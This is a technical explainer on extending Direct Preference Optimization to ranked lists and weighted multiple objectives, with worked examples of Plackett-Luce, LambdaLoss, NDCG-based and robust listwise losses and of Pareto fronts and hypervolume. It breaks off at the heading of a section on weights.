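# Multi-objective preference optimisation for language models: learning from rankings and weighted goals instead of single pairs

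## Background: preference pairs, ranked lists and weighted goals

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which responses are better. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after some fine-tuning on example answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model to favour the one a rater marked as better. Researchers have since extended DPO to train on ranked lists of responses instead of single pairs, or on several goals at once, such as helpfulness, honesty and fluency, with numerical weights that set how much each goal counts. Much of the interest in weights comes from the hope that a user could change them after training and get a different balance of behaviour from the same model. Whether changing the weights shifts the behaviour reliably, and in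 the direction the user asked for, is a separate question from whether the training works.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Preference training changes the policy to raise the probability of responses people like.

Before DPO, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally,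 the researchers used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the language model to produce responses with a high reward.

The middle step needs a rule that connects numbers to choices, since the contractors gave orderings and the reward model has to produce scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

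$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The full notation for the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding a hundred to both doesn't change it.

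Researchers train the reward model by finding rewards that make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula. This means minimising the average of the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected (the loser).

Maximising the learned reward without any restraint tends to go wrong. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that drifts far enough can end up with responses that score well and are bad. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full objective is

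$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they part. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Besides keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, the penalty helps to preserve variety, because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

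### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF works, but it is laborious because it needs a separate reward model and the language model must keep generating new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to optimise the same objective with an ordinary classification loss on the preference pairs. The derivation starts from the exact solution to the objective above.

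Take one prompt. The quantity to maximise is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution by taking the reference policy and multiplying each probability by the exponential of the reward over beta:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

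The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$, that probability rises to more than 99.99%. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the optimal policy stays to the reference policy.

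The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is now a log-ratio of two probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking it to make the observed choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for one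 pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The score $s(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, and the fraction compares the probabilities that the two policies give to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The implicit reward is therefore beta times the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability has changed since the start of training. The policy and the reference policy are enough to compute it, so no separate reward model is needed. $Z(x)$ can be dropped because it depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. $Z(x)$ also cancels for ranked lists under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings.

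The equivalence with RLHF assumes that raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes and that the policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, so the case for DPO depends on experimental results as well as the derivation. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO's. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that developers have widely adopted DPO for production-scale models and that OpenAI supports it in its fine-tuning service for the GPT-4.1 series.

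### The loss on a single pair

The following example uses invented numbers and $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The calculations use the natural logarithm of a response's probability, which is well below zero for a response of a few dozen words. Training begins with the policy equal to the reference policy.

| State of the policy | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, preferred | Implicit reward, rejected | Difference | Loss |
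|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −38 | −41 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall, rejected falls further | −42 | −47 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

At the start, both implicit rewards are zero, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The reference policy assigns the rejected response a higher probability, but this doesn't affect the rewards because they measure change from the reference. In the second row, the log-probability of the preferred response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 3. Multiplying these changes by beta gives rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. The difference of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%, and the loss drops to 0.474.

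With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same movement would give a difference of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079. Drifting further would then reduce the loss very little, so $\beta$ limits drift as the KL penalty does, even though the loss has no penalty term.

In the last row, both responses have become less probable, the preferred one by a factor of about seven, yet the loss is lower than before. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) makes the general point that the DPO objective depends on the difference between the scores, so it does not explicitly require the preferred response to become more likely. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the pair contains no information about whether those are good.

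### What a pair leaves out

The missing information about other responses is often available. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which the researchers split into pairs, giving six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, note that lists are practical to collect because a rater who has read the prompt can judge a few more responses with little extra effort. They object that losses built on pairs ignore the structure of the whole list, and that most methods, including some that do use the list, also discard the size of the gaps between responses, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

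A preference pair also does not record which goal decided the judgement. During InstructGPT's training, the researchers prioritised helpfulness when their criteria conflicted, but in the final evaluations they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same two responses could therefore receive opposite labels in training and evaluation.

An invented example illustrates both gaps. A user writes: "Write the opening of a cover letter for a job as a data analyst. I have used Python for two weeks." Raters score each of four responses from 0 to 10 on honesty and, separately, on helpfulness, which here means how well the text would serve the application.

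| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A: a polished opening that claims five years of Python | 9 | 2 |
| B: a polished opening that speaks of "growing experience" with Python | 7 | 6 |
| C: a plain opening that gives the two weeks outright | 3 | 9 |
| D: one clumsy sentence about "some Python skills" | 2 | 5 |

The order is A, B, C, D for helpfulness and C, B, D, A for honesty. Both rankings place B and C above D, but they disagree about the other four of the six possible pairs. If a dataset contains only the pair A and B, with A as the winner, a model trained with DPO learns to favour the invented five years and learns nothing about C or D. If two raters with different goals in mind label that pair in opposite ways, the loss is lowest when the lie in A and the mild stretch in B have equal implicit rewards, even though each rater preferred one to the other.

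A full ranking would close the first gap but not the second, because whoever produces a single list still has to decide where A belongs. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) state formally that, in general, no single score can order the responses the same way every criterion does. They add that the criteria often conflict in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that rates responses separately on each one.

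### Weights, fronts and hypervolume

One way to deal with conflicting goals is to keep a separate reward for each and state how much each one matters. The weight vector $w$ is a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. Scalarisation turns the separate rewards into a single number, most often through the weighted sum

$$w^{\top} r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_m r_m.$$

With equal weights on helpfulness and honesty, the cover letters score 5.5 for A, 6.5 for B, 6 for C and 3.5 for D, so B ranks first. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on honesty put A first with 7.6, and reversing them puts C first with 7.8. The top response changes only when the helpfulness weight crosses about 0.43 or 0.67, so moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves B first.

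D never wins, whatever the weights, because B is better on both goals. In general, one outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that nothing dominates, here A, B and C. Moving from one of these to another always means doing worse on at least one goal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same definition to policies, comparing their expected reward on each objective. In our example, each letter would then stand for a model that always answers in that style.

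Comparing two methods then means comparing two sets of points, and researchers usually want a single number for each set. A popular choice is the hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator* that it is appealing because it reflects both how close the points lie to the true front and how well they spread along it, and because a set that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. To bound this region, the researcher picks a reference point. For rewards, where higher is better, this point is a poor outcome that marks the lower limit, as in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025).

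With two goals, the hypervolume is an area. Here helpfulness is on the horizontal axis, honesty is on the vertical axis, and the reference point is (0, 0). Each model dominates the rectangle between the reference point and its own position. The rectangles for A, B and C overlap, and their union is shaped like a staircase. Its height is 9 (from C) between 0 and 3 on the helpfulness axis, 6 (from B) between 3 and 7, and 2 (from A) between 7 and 9, so the total area is 27 + 24 + 4 = 55. D lies inside this region and adds nothing. Without B the total would be 39, so B contributes 16.

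*APEX* (2026) notes that the choice of reference point affects how a hypervolume should be interpreted. In the example, adding B raises the area from 39 to 55, a gain of 41%. With the reference point at (2, 1), the same addition raises it from 14 to 30, a gain of 114%. Readers therefore need to know the reference point to interpret a percentage improvement in hypervolume.

Hypervolume also depends on which points a method can reach, not on which weights lead to them. Suppose a system produces the honest letter C when the user puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and the boastful letter A when the user puts 0.8 on honesty. Its controls are backwards, but its hypervolume is still 55. A high hypervolume shows that the system can produce good trade-offs. Checking whether the weights steer it correctly requires looking at each objective separately as its weight changes.

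### Three promises

The literature on these extensions of DPO offers three different benefits, and papers often present them together.

Liu and colleagues argue that a policy may learn more effectively from a whole ranked list than from separate pairs. The list can be ordered by general quality, so this needs no weights or second goal. A fair test would train two models on the same ranked responses, one with a listwise loss and one with DPO applied to all the pairs. If DPO used only one pair per prompt, the test couldn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of more data.

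Another option is to fix a chosen compromise in training. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single reward in the KL-penalised objective with the weighted sum $w^{\top} r$ and trains a separate model for each weight vector. The developer decides before training that honesty has a weight of, say, 0.7, and that balance is built into the finished model. Hayes and colleagues consider a single policy of this kind appropriate when the preferences are known in advance and unlikely to change. Zhou and colleagues also describe users choosing among the finished models at inference, when the models are in use, but each model's balance is fixed, and every further option requires another training run and another stored copy.

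The most ambitious methods aim to let the user change the trade-off between objectives at inference, with no further training. Hayes and colleagues argue that this is useful because developers may not know the preferences at training time, people change their minds, and a system prepared for many trade-offs can switch without a period of poor behaviour while it relearns. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model to follow weights written in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Other groups train one expert model per objective and combine the experts at inference, either by averaging their parameters or by mixing their next-word predictions, in proportions that depend on the user's weights.

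In all of these designs, the weights enter the computation that produces the response. A weight-conditioned policy is a distribution $\pi(y \mid x, w)$, with the weights $w$ as an input alongside the prompt $x$. An ordinary policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ doesn't take the weights as input, so once trained, it gives the same distribution over responses to a prompt whatever balance the user wants, even if researchers used several weightings during training.

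Evidence for one promise therefore does little to support the others. A listwise loss could improve a model's answers without giving the user anything to adjust. A set of separately trained models along a clean Pareto front would show that the trade-off is real and that training can reach different points on it, but not that any single model can move between them. Control at inference could work well with plain pairs. Sun and colleagues combine rankings and adjustable weights in one method, and they state that changing the weights at inference personalises the model without altering its parameters. A higher average on standard benchmarks would support their training method but would not test their claim about the weights.

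## Theory: what a ranking adds to a pair

DPO can learn from a ranking without any change to the loss by training on every pair the ranking contains, a method called all-pairs DPO. A loss designed for whole lists is worth having only if it gets more out of the same ranking than all-pairs DPO does. It might use the order more efficiently or use information that the pairs leave out, such as how much better one response is than the next.

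### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model describes how a rater produces a ranking. The rater picks the best response on the list, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses still available. With $K$ responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is the product over the stages:

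$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues turn this into a training loss in an appendix to the DPO paper. They replace each reward with the implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, as they do for pairs. Every exponential then contains the same factor, $Z(x)^\beta$. It multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels at each stage. Writing $s_k$ for the implicit reward of $y_k$ and taking the negative logarithm gives

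$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

For two responses there is only one stage. Its probability is $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, which equals $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose three responses, from best to worst, have implicit rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1. The probability of choosing the best response first is 2.718/5.367, or 0.506, and the probability of then choosing the middle one is 1.649/2.649, or 0.622. The ranking therefore has a probability of 0.315 and a loss of 1.15. All-pairs DPO has a loss of 1.26, the sum of three pairwise losses (0.474 for best against middle, 0.313 for best against worst and 0.474 for middle against worst).

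The last comparison is the same in both calculations, but Plackett-Luce handles the top response as one three-way choice, while all-pairs DPO handles it as two separate contests. Adding pairwise losses treats the three contests as independent, which allows cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At these scores, the two possible cycles take up 21% of the probability, although no ranking can contain one. Plackett-Luce divides all the probability among the six possible rankings. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) make the same point in statistical terms in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*: splitting a ranking into pairs replaces the joint likelihood with a composite one, which is less efficient.

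The two losses also change the scores differently. In the example, the gradient of the Plackett-Luce loss raises the best response's score with a strength of 0.49, raises the middle one slightly (0.07) and lowers the worst (0.56). All-pairs DPO raises the best and lowers the worst with a strength of 0.65 each, and doesn't change the middle one because the effects of its two comparisons cancel. The changes sum to zero in both cases because adding the same amount to every score changes neither loss. A listwise loss of this kind therefore doesn't stop the preferred response from becoming less probable, a weakness it shares with DPO on single pairs.

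### Using the gaps as well as the order

Many datasets contain a score for each response, but the Plackett-Luce loss uses only the order of those scores. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists of labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), which the Plackett-Luce loss and all-pairs DPO treat identically. Yet the first list contains an excellent response and a terrible one, while another rater might easily put the three responses in the second list in a different order. Training on a fixed order also has no natural stopping point, because widening the gaps between the model's scores always lowers the loss, even when the responses are nearly equal in quality.

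Softmax cross-entropy addresses this by giving the model a target distribution over the list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

The fraction is the model's predicted probability that response $i$ is the best, and $p_i$ is the target. In the version that Liu and colleagues test, $p_i$ is the label of response $i$ divided by the sum of the labels. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, so the labels determine how far apart the scores should be. The gap between the top two scores that minimises the loss is 0.68 for the first list and 0.02 for the second.

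*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives a closely related loss from a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the optimal policy and $K-1$ from the reference policy, shuffles them and reveals their rewards. The task is to guess which response came from the optimal policy. Since that policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature, Bayes' rule gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, which becomes its target $p_i$. With the labels (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and $\alpha = 1$, the targets are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best response's target rises to 99%. For two responses, letting $\alpha$ shrink to zero gives DPO.

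Chen and colleagues prove that minimising this loss recovers the optimal policy if the model is flexible enough and the responses come from the reference policy. In practice they use the implicit reward with its factor of $\beta$. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, so $\alpha\beta$ controls how close the optimal policy stays to the reference policy.

Their loss depends only on differences between scores, so the falling-probability problem remains. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a variant that scores each response by itself:

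$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[p_i \log \sigma(s_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log \sigma(-s_i)\Big].$$

Its first term raises a response's score and the second lowers it. When training starts and all the scores are zero, scores rise for responses with a target above $1/K$ and fall for the others.

LambdaLoss, which comes from research on search engines, keeps the pairwise losses but gives each pair its own weight. Liu and colleagues use it as the basis of their method LiPO-λ:

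$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D(k_i)} - \frac{1}{D(k_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$, and $G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1$ is its gain. Its position when the responses are sorted by the model's current scores is $k_i$, and $D(k_i) = \log_2(1 + k_i)$ discounts lower positions. The weight is large when the labels are far apart and when one of the two responses is near the top of the model's ranking. Because the positions depend on the other responses, the loss is listwise even though its formula contains only pairs.

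The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is the amount by which a ranking's discounted cumulative gain (DCG) changes if responses $i$ and $j$ swap places. Search researchers use DCG, the sum of $G_i/D(k_i)$ over the list, to grade rankings. Dividing it by the largest DCG possible for that list gives the normalised version, NDCG, which equals 1 for a perfect order.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, a method they later renamed Permutative Preference Alignment, train on NDCG itself. The obstacle is that NDCG changes only when two responses swap places. A small change in the scores usually leaves it exactly where it was, so it provides no gradient. Zhao and colleagues replace the sorted order with a table of soft positions, $P_{kj}$, which gives the share of position $k$ that response $j$ occupies. With scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the top response holds 57%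 of first place, the middle one 35% and the last 8%. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the top response's share to 99%. In this table each position's shares add up to one, but each response's shares may not, so they rescale the table until both do. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NDCG}} = -\frac{1}{\text{maxDCG}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{j} P_{kj}\, G_j}{\log_2(1+k)}.$$

The table below applies the formulas to the two lists of labels, again with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.

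| Quantity | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce loss | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| All-pairs DPO loss | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Softmax targets (label shares) | 0.660, 0.333, 0.007 | 0.340, 0.333, 0.327 |
| LambdaLoss weight, best and middle | 0.211 | 0.0036 |
| LambdaLoss weight, best and worst | 0.490 | 0.0098 |
| LambdaLoss weight, middle and worst | 0.053 | 0.0013 |
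| NDCG lost by swapping best and middle | 0.169 | 0.004 |

LambdaLoss pushes about 40 to 60 times less hard on the second list. It also gives the bottom pair of the first list a ninth of the weight of the best-and-worst pair. It is unclear whether this emphasis on the top suits a language model, because researchers designed the discount for people scanning search results, who mostly look at the first few. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024), which also trains on NDCG, argues that the discount carries over because human preference rankings also prioritise the better responses.

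### How much efficiency the theory proves

The usual theoretical argument for a listwise loss comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which compares two ways of estimating a reward function from rankings of $K$ responses. One maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of each full ranking. The other splits each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and applies Bradley-Terry, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both estimates converge to the true reward as the number of rankings grows, but the full-ranking estimate has a smaller asymptotic variance.

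The proof assumes that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and response. In a language model, training changes the features too. Zhu and colleagues also assume short lists, since people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite advice to use no more than seven. For a finite number of rankings, their guarantee is weaker for the full-ranking method because the bound on its squared error contains a factor of $K^4$ that the bound for pairs lacks. They think this reflects a loose proof and not a real disadvantage.

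The theorem's formulas for the two variances are easy to evaluate when the $K$ responses are equally good and each has its own reward parameter. To match the accuracy of the Plackett-Luce estimate, the all-pairs method then needs 3.7% more rankings when $K$ is three, 6.5% more when it is four and 14% more when it is nine. The difference approaches 33% for very long lists. One ranking of four responses gives the Plackett-Luce estimate about as much information as 3.8 independent pairs, and the all-pairs estimate about as much as 3.6, so in this case nearly all the benefit comes from having the ranking rather than from the choice of loss. The figures will differ when the responses vary in quality.

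In related problems, the benefit of rankings also comes from the extra comparisons. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that, under Plackett-Luce, comparisons between non-overlapping pairs from one list are independent. One ranking of $K$ responses therefore supplies $\lfloor K/2 \rfloor$ independent comparisons, so an algorithm needs fewer queries to a rater. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies a learner that tries to find the best item by repeatedly choosing which items to show. If the rater names only the winner, showing larger sets instead of pairs does not reduce the order of magnitude of the number of queries, but ranked feedback does. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same when the goal is to rank all the items. Learning the order of the top $m$ in each set cuts the required number of queries by a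 factor of about $m$.

A better reward estimate doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has. This happens because some responses appear rarely in the data. Being cautious about those responses avoids this failure, and they see this as a justification for penalties such as the KL term in RLHF.

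### Where the Plackett-Luce assumptions fail

In the Plackett-Luce model, the ratio between the chances of choosing two responses stays the same whatever else is on the list. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this assumption is wrong for text. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a language model offers "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so adding it should leave the share choosing "dog" at one half. The Plackett-Luce model instead gives each word a third.

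This problem arises in practice because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Xu and colleagues consider raters who pick the best of four answers to a question, one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of raters prefer GPT-4's style, the learned reward is higher for GPT-3.5, because the votes for GPT-4's style are split among three similar answers. In an invented example where 70% of raters prefer the informative style, each GPT-4 answer receives about 23% of the votes, while the short answer gets the other 30% and appears to be the best.

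A full ranking avoids the reversal but still distorts the estimate. Suppose the same raters rank all four answers, putting those of the same style in random order. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to these rankings gives an informative answer an 80% chance of beating the short one, when the true figure is 70%. The all-pairs method recovers the 70% exactly, because the duplicates do not affect the direct comparison between any two answers. The small efficiency gain that Zhu and colleagues prove can therefore come with a systematic error when their assumption fails.

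*Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) gives more general support for splitting rankings into pairs. It considers models in which an item's appeal to a rater is a fixed value plus independent random noise, a family that includes Plackett-Luce. In these models, splitting rankings into pairs finds the best item with the optimal order of magnitude of data, even without independence of irrelevant alternatives. However, the noise must be independent between items, which it isn't for near-copies of the same answer.

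Ties are also a problem for Plackett-Luce, which assigns probabilities only to strict orders. Two responses with the same label must be put in an arbitrary order, and the loss then pushes their scores apart. Liu and colleagues note that ties are common in ranking data. Softmax cross-entropy gives tied responses equal targets, but all-pairs DPO and LambdaLoss sum only over pairs with different labels, so they discard the information that tied responses are equally good. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes a 1970 model by the statistician Roger Davidson that uses this information. The model gives "no preference" its own probability, proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' strengths.

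Ranks can also be wrong, and the damage depends on where the error falls. In the three-response example, swapping the top two responses raises the Plackett-Luce loss from 1.15 to 1.49. Moving the worst response to first place raises it to 2.15 and trains the model to favour that response over the others.

### Losses for unreliable rankings

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the Plackett-Luce loss but stop trusting the ranking completely. They imagine an adversary who can shift a fraction $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other rankings, and they minimise the loss under the worst such shift. This works out as a mixture:

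$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho \max_{\text{rankings}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}.$$

A list of $K$ responses has $K!$ possible rankings, but Wu and colleagues prove that the worst one always orders the responses from the model's lowest score to its highest, so finding it takes a single sort. In the example, the reversed ranking has a loss of 2.65, and with $\rho = 0.1$ the robust loss is 1.30.

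The second term penalises overconfidence. As the scores move apart, the recorded ranking becomes more probable, but the loss from the reversed ranking grows large. For two responses and $\rho = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the recorded preference with a probability of 90%. The correction is the same for every list, whether the ranking is clear or nearly a tie. Wu and colleagues also prove that training reaches the global minimum if the lists are fixed and the policy is log-linear, a much simpler form than a neural network. If the policy generates its own lists during training, they prove only that it gets close to a point where the objective is locally flat. In their tests, the correction helped most when the wrong response was ranked first, and $\rho$ needed tuning.

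In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) question the choice of Plackett-Luce. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), turns many models of human choice into training losses by substituting the implicit reward into the choice model and maximising the probability of the observed choices. The feedback can be a single best response, a full ranking or only the top $k$ places. Ranking only the top places is useful because the lower ones are often the hardest to judge. In their experiments with lists of five responses, ranking more places did not always help.

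One of their models, Mallows-RMJ, uses positions instead of reward gaps. It assumes an underlying order of the responses and a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1, which is smaller when raters agree more. Each step down the order multiplies the chance of being chosen by $\phi$. With $\phi = 0.5$ and three responses, the chances are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, whether the responses are nearly equal or far apart. For a single pair, Tang and Feng smooth the resulting loss into

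$$-\log \phi(x) \cdot \sigma(s_l - s_w),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\phi(x)$ is an estimate for each prompt.

Tang and Feng suggest that relying on order alone protects the model against noisy labels and wrong assumptions about raters. The smoothed loss, $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$, protects against noisy labels in another way. When the policy scores the rejected response 4 points above the preferred one, the DPO gradient has a strength of 0.98, close to its maximum, while the gradient of the smoothed loss has a strength of only 0.02. This helps if the label is a mistake, but if the policy is wrong, the smoothed loss will be slow to correct it.

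Liu and colleagues recommend the opposite, that the loss should use the size of the gaps. Which approach is better depends on the labels, because gaps from an accurate scorer are informative, while gaps from a scorer that gets only the order right are misleading. Mallows-RMJ doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, since placing a third response between two others changes the ratio of their probabilities. But it still treats duplicates as separate responses. If the underlying order is dog, cat, feline and $\phi$ is 0.5, adding "feline" lowers the share for "dog" from 67% to 57%.

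Haldar and colleagues do without a model of how raters choose. Their method, f-RPO, defines one distribution that favours high-ranked responses and another that favours low-ranked ones, and trains the implicit reward to tell them apart. The name refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, each of which leads to a different loss. With three responses, the weights that Haldar and colleagues recommend and a measure called total variation, the loss is

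$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[-\tfrac{2}{3}\sigma(s_1) - \tfrac{1}{9}\sigma(s_2) + \tfrac{7}{9}\sigma(s_3)\Big].$$

In f-RPO, each response contributes to the loss through its own score instead of a difference between scores. Since $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, one mislabelled list can add only a limited amount to the loss, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss has no upper limit. With two responses, f-RPO reduces to an earlier divergence-based loss for pairs, not to DPO.

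Haldar and colleagues prove that at the optimum the implicit rewards never reverse the true order of the responses. The policy's own probabilities also follow that order if $\beta$ is small enough to outweigh any contrary preference in the reference policy. The proof requires suitable weights on the ranks, candidate responses drawn independently from one distribution, and no ties. It also assumes that every recorded ranking follows a single underlying measure of quality without error. The cover letters from the background section have no such measure, because ranking them by helpfulness gives a different order from ranking them by honesty.

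## Theory: what weights on several goals can and cannot do

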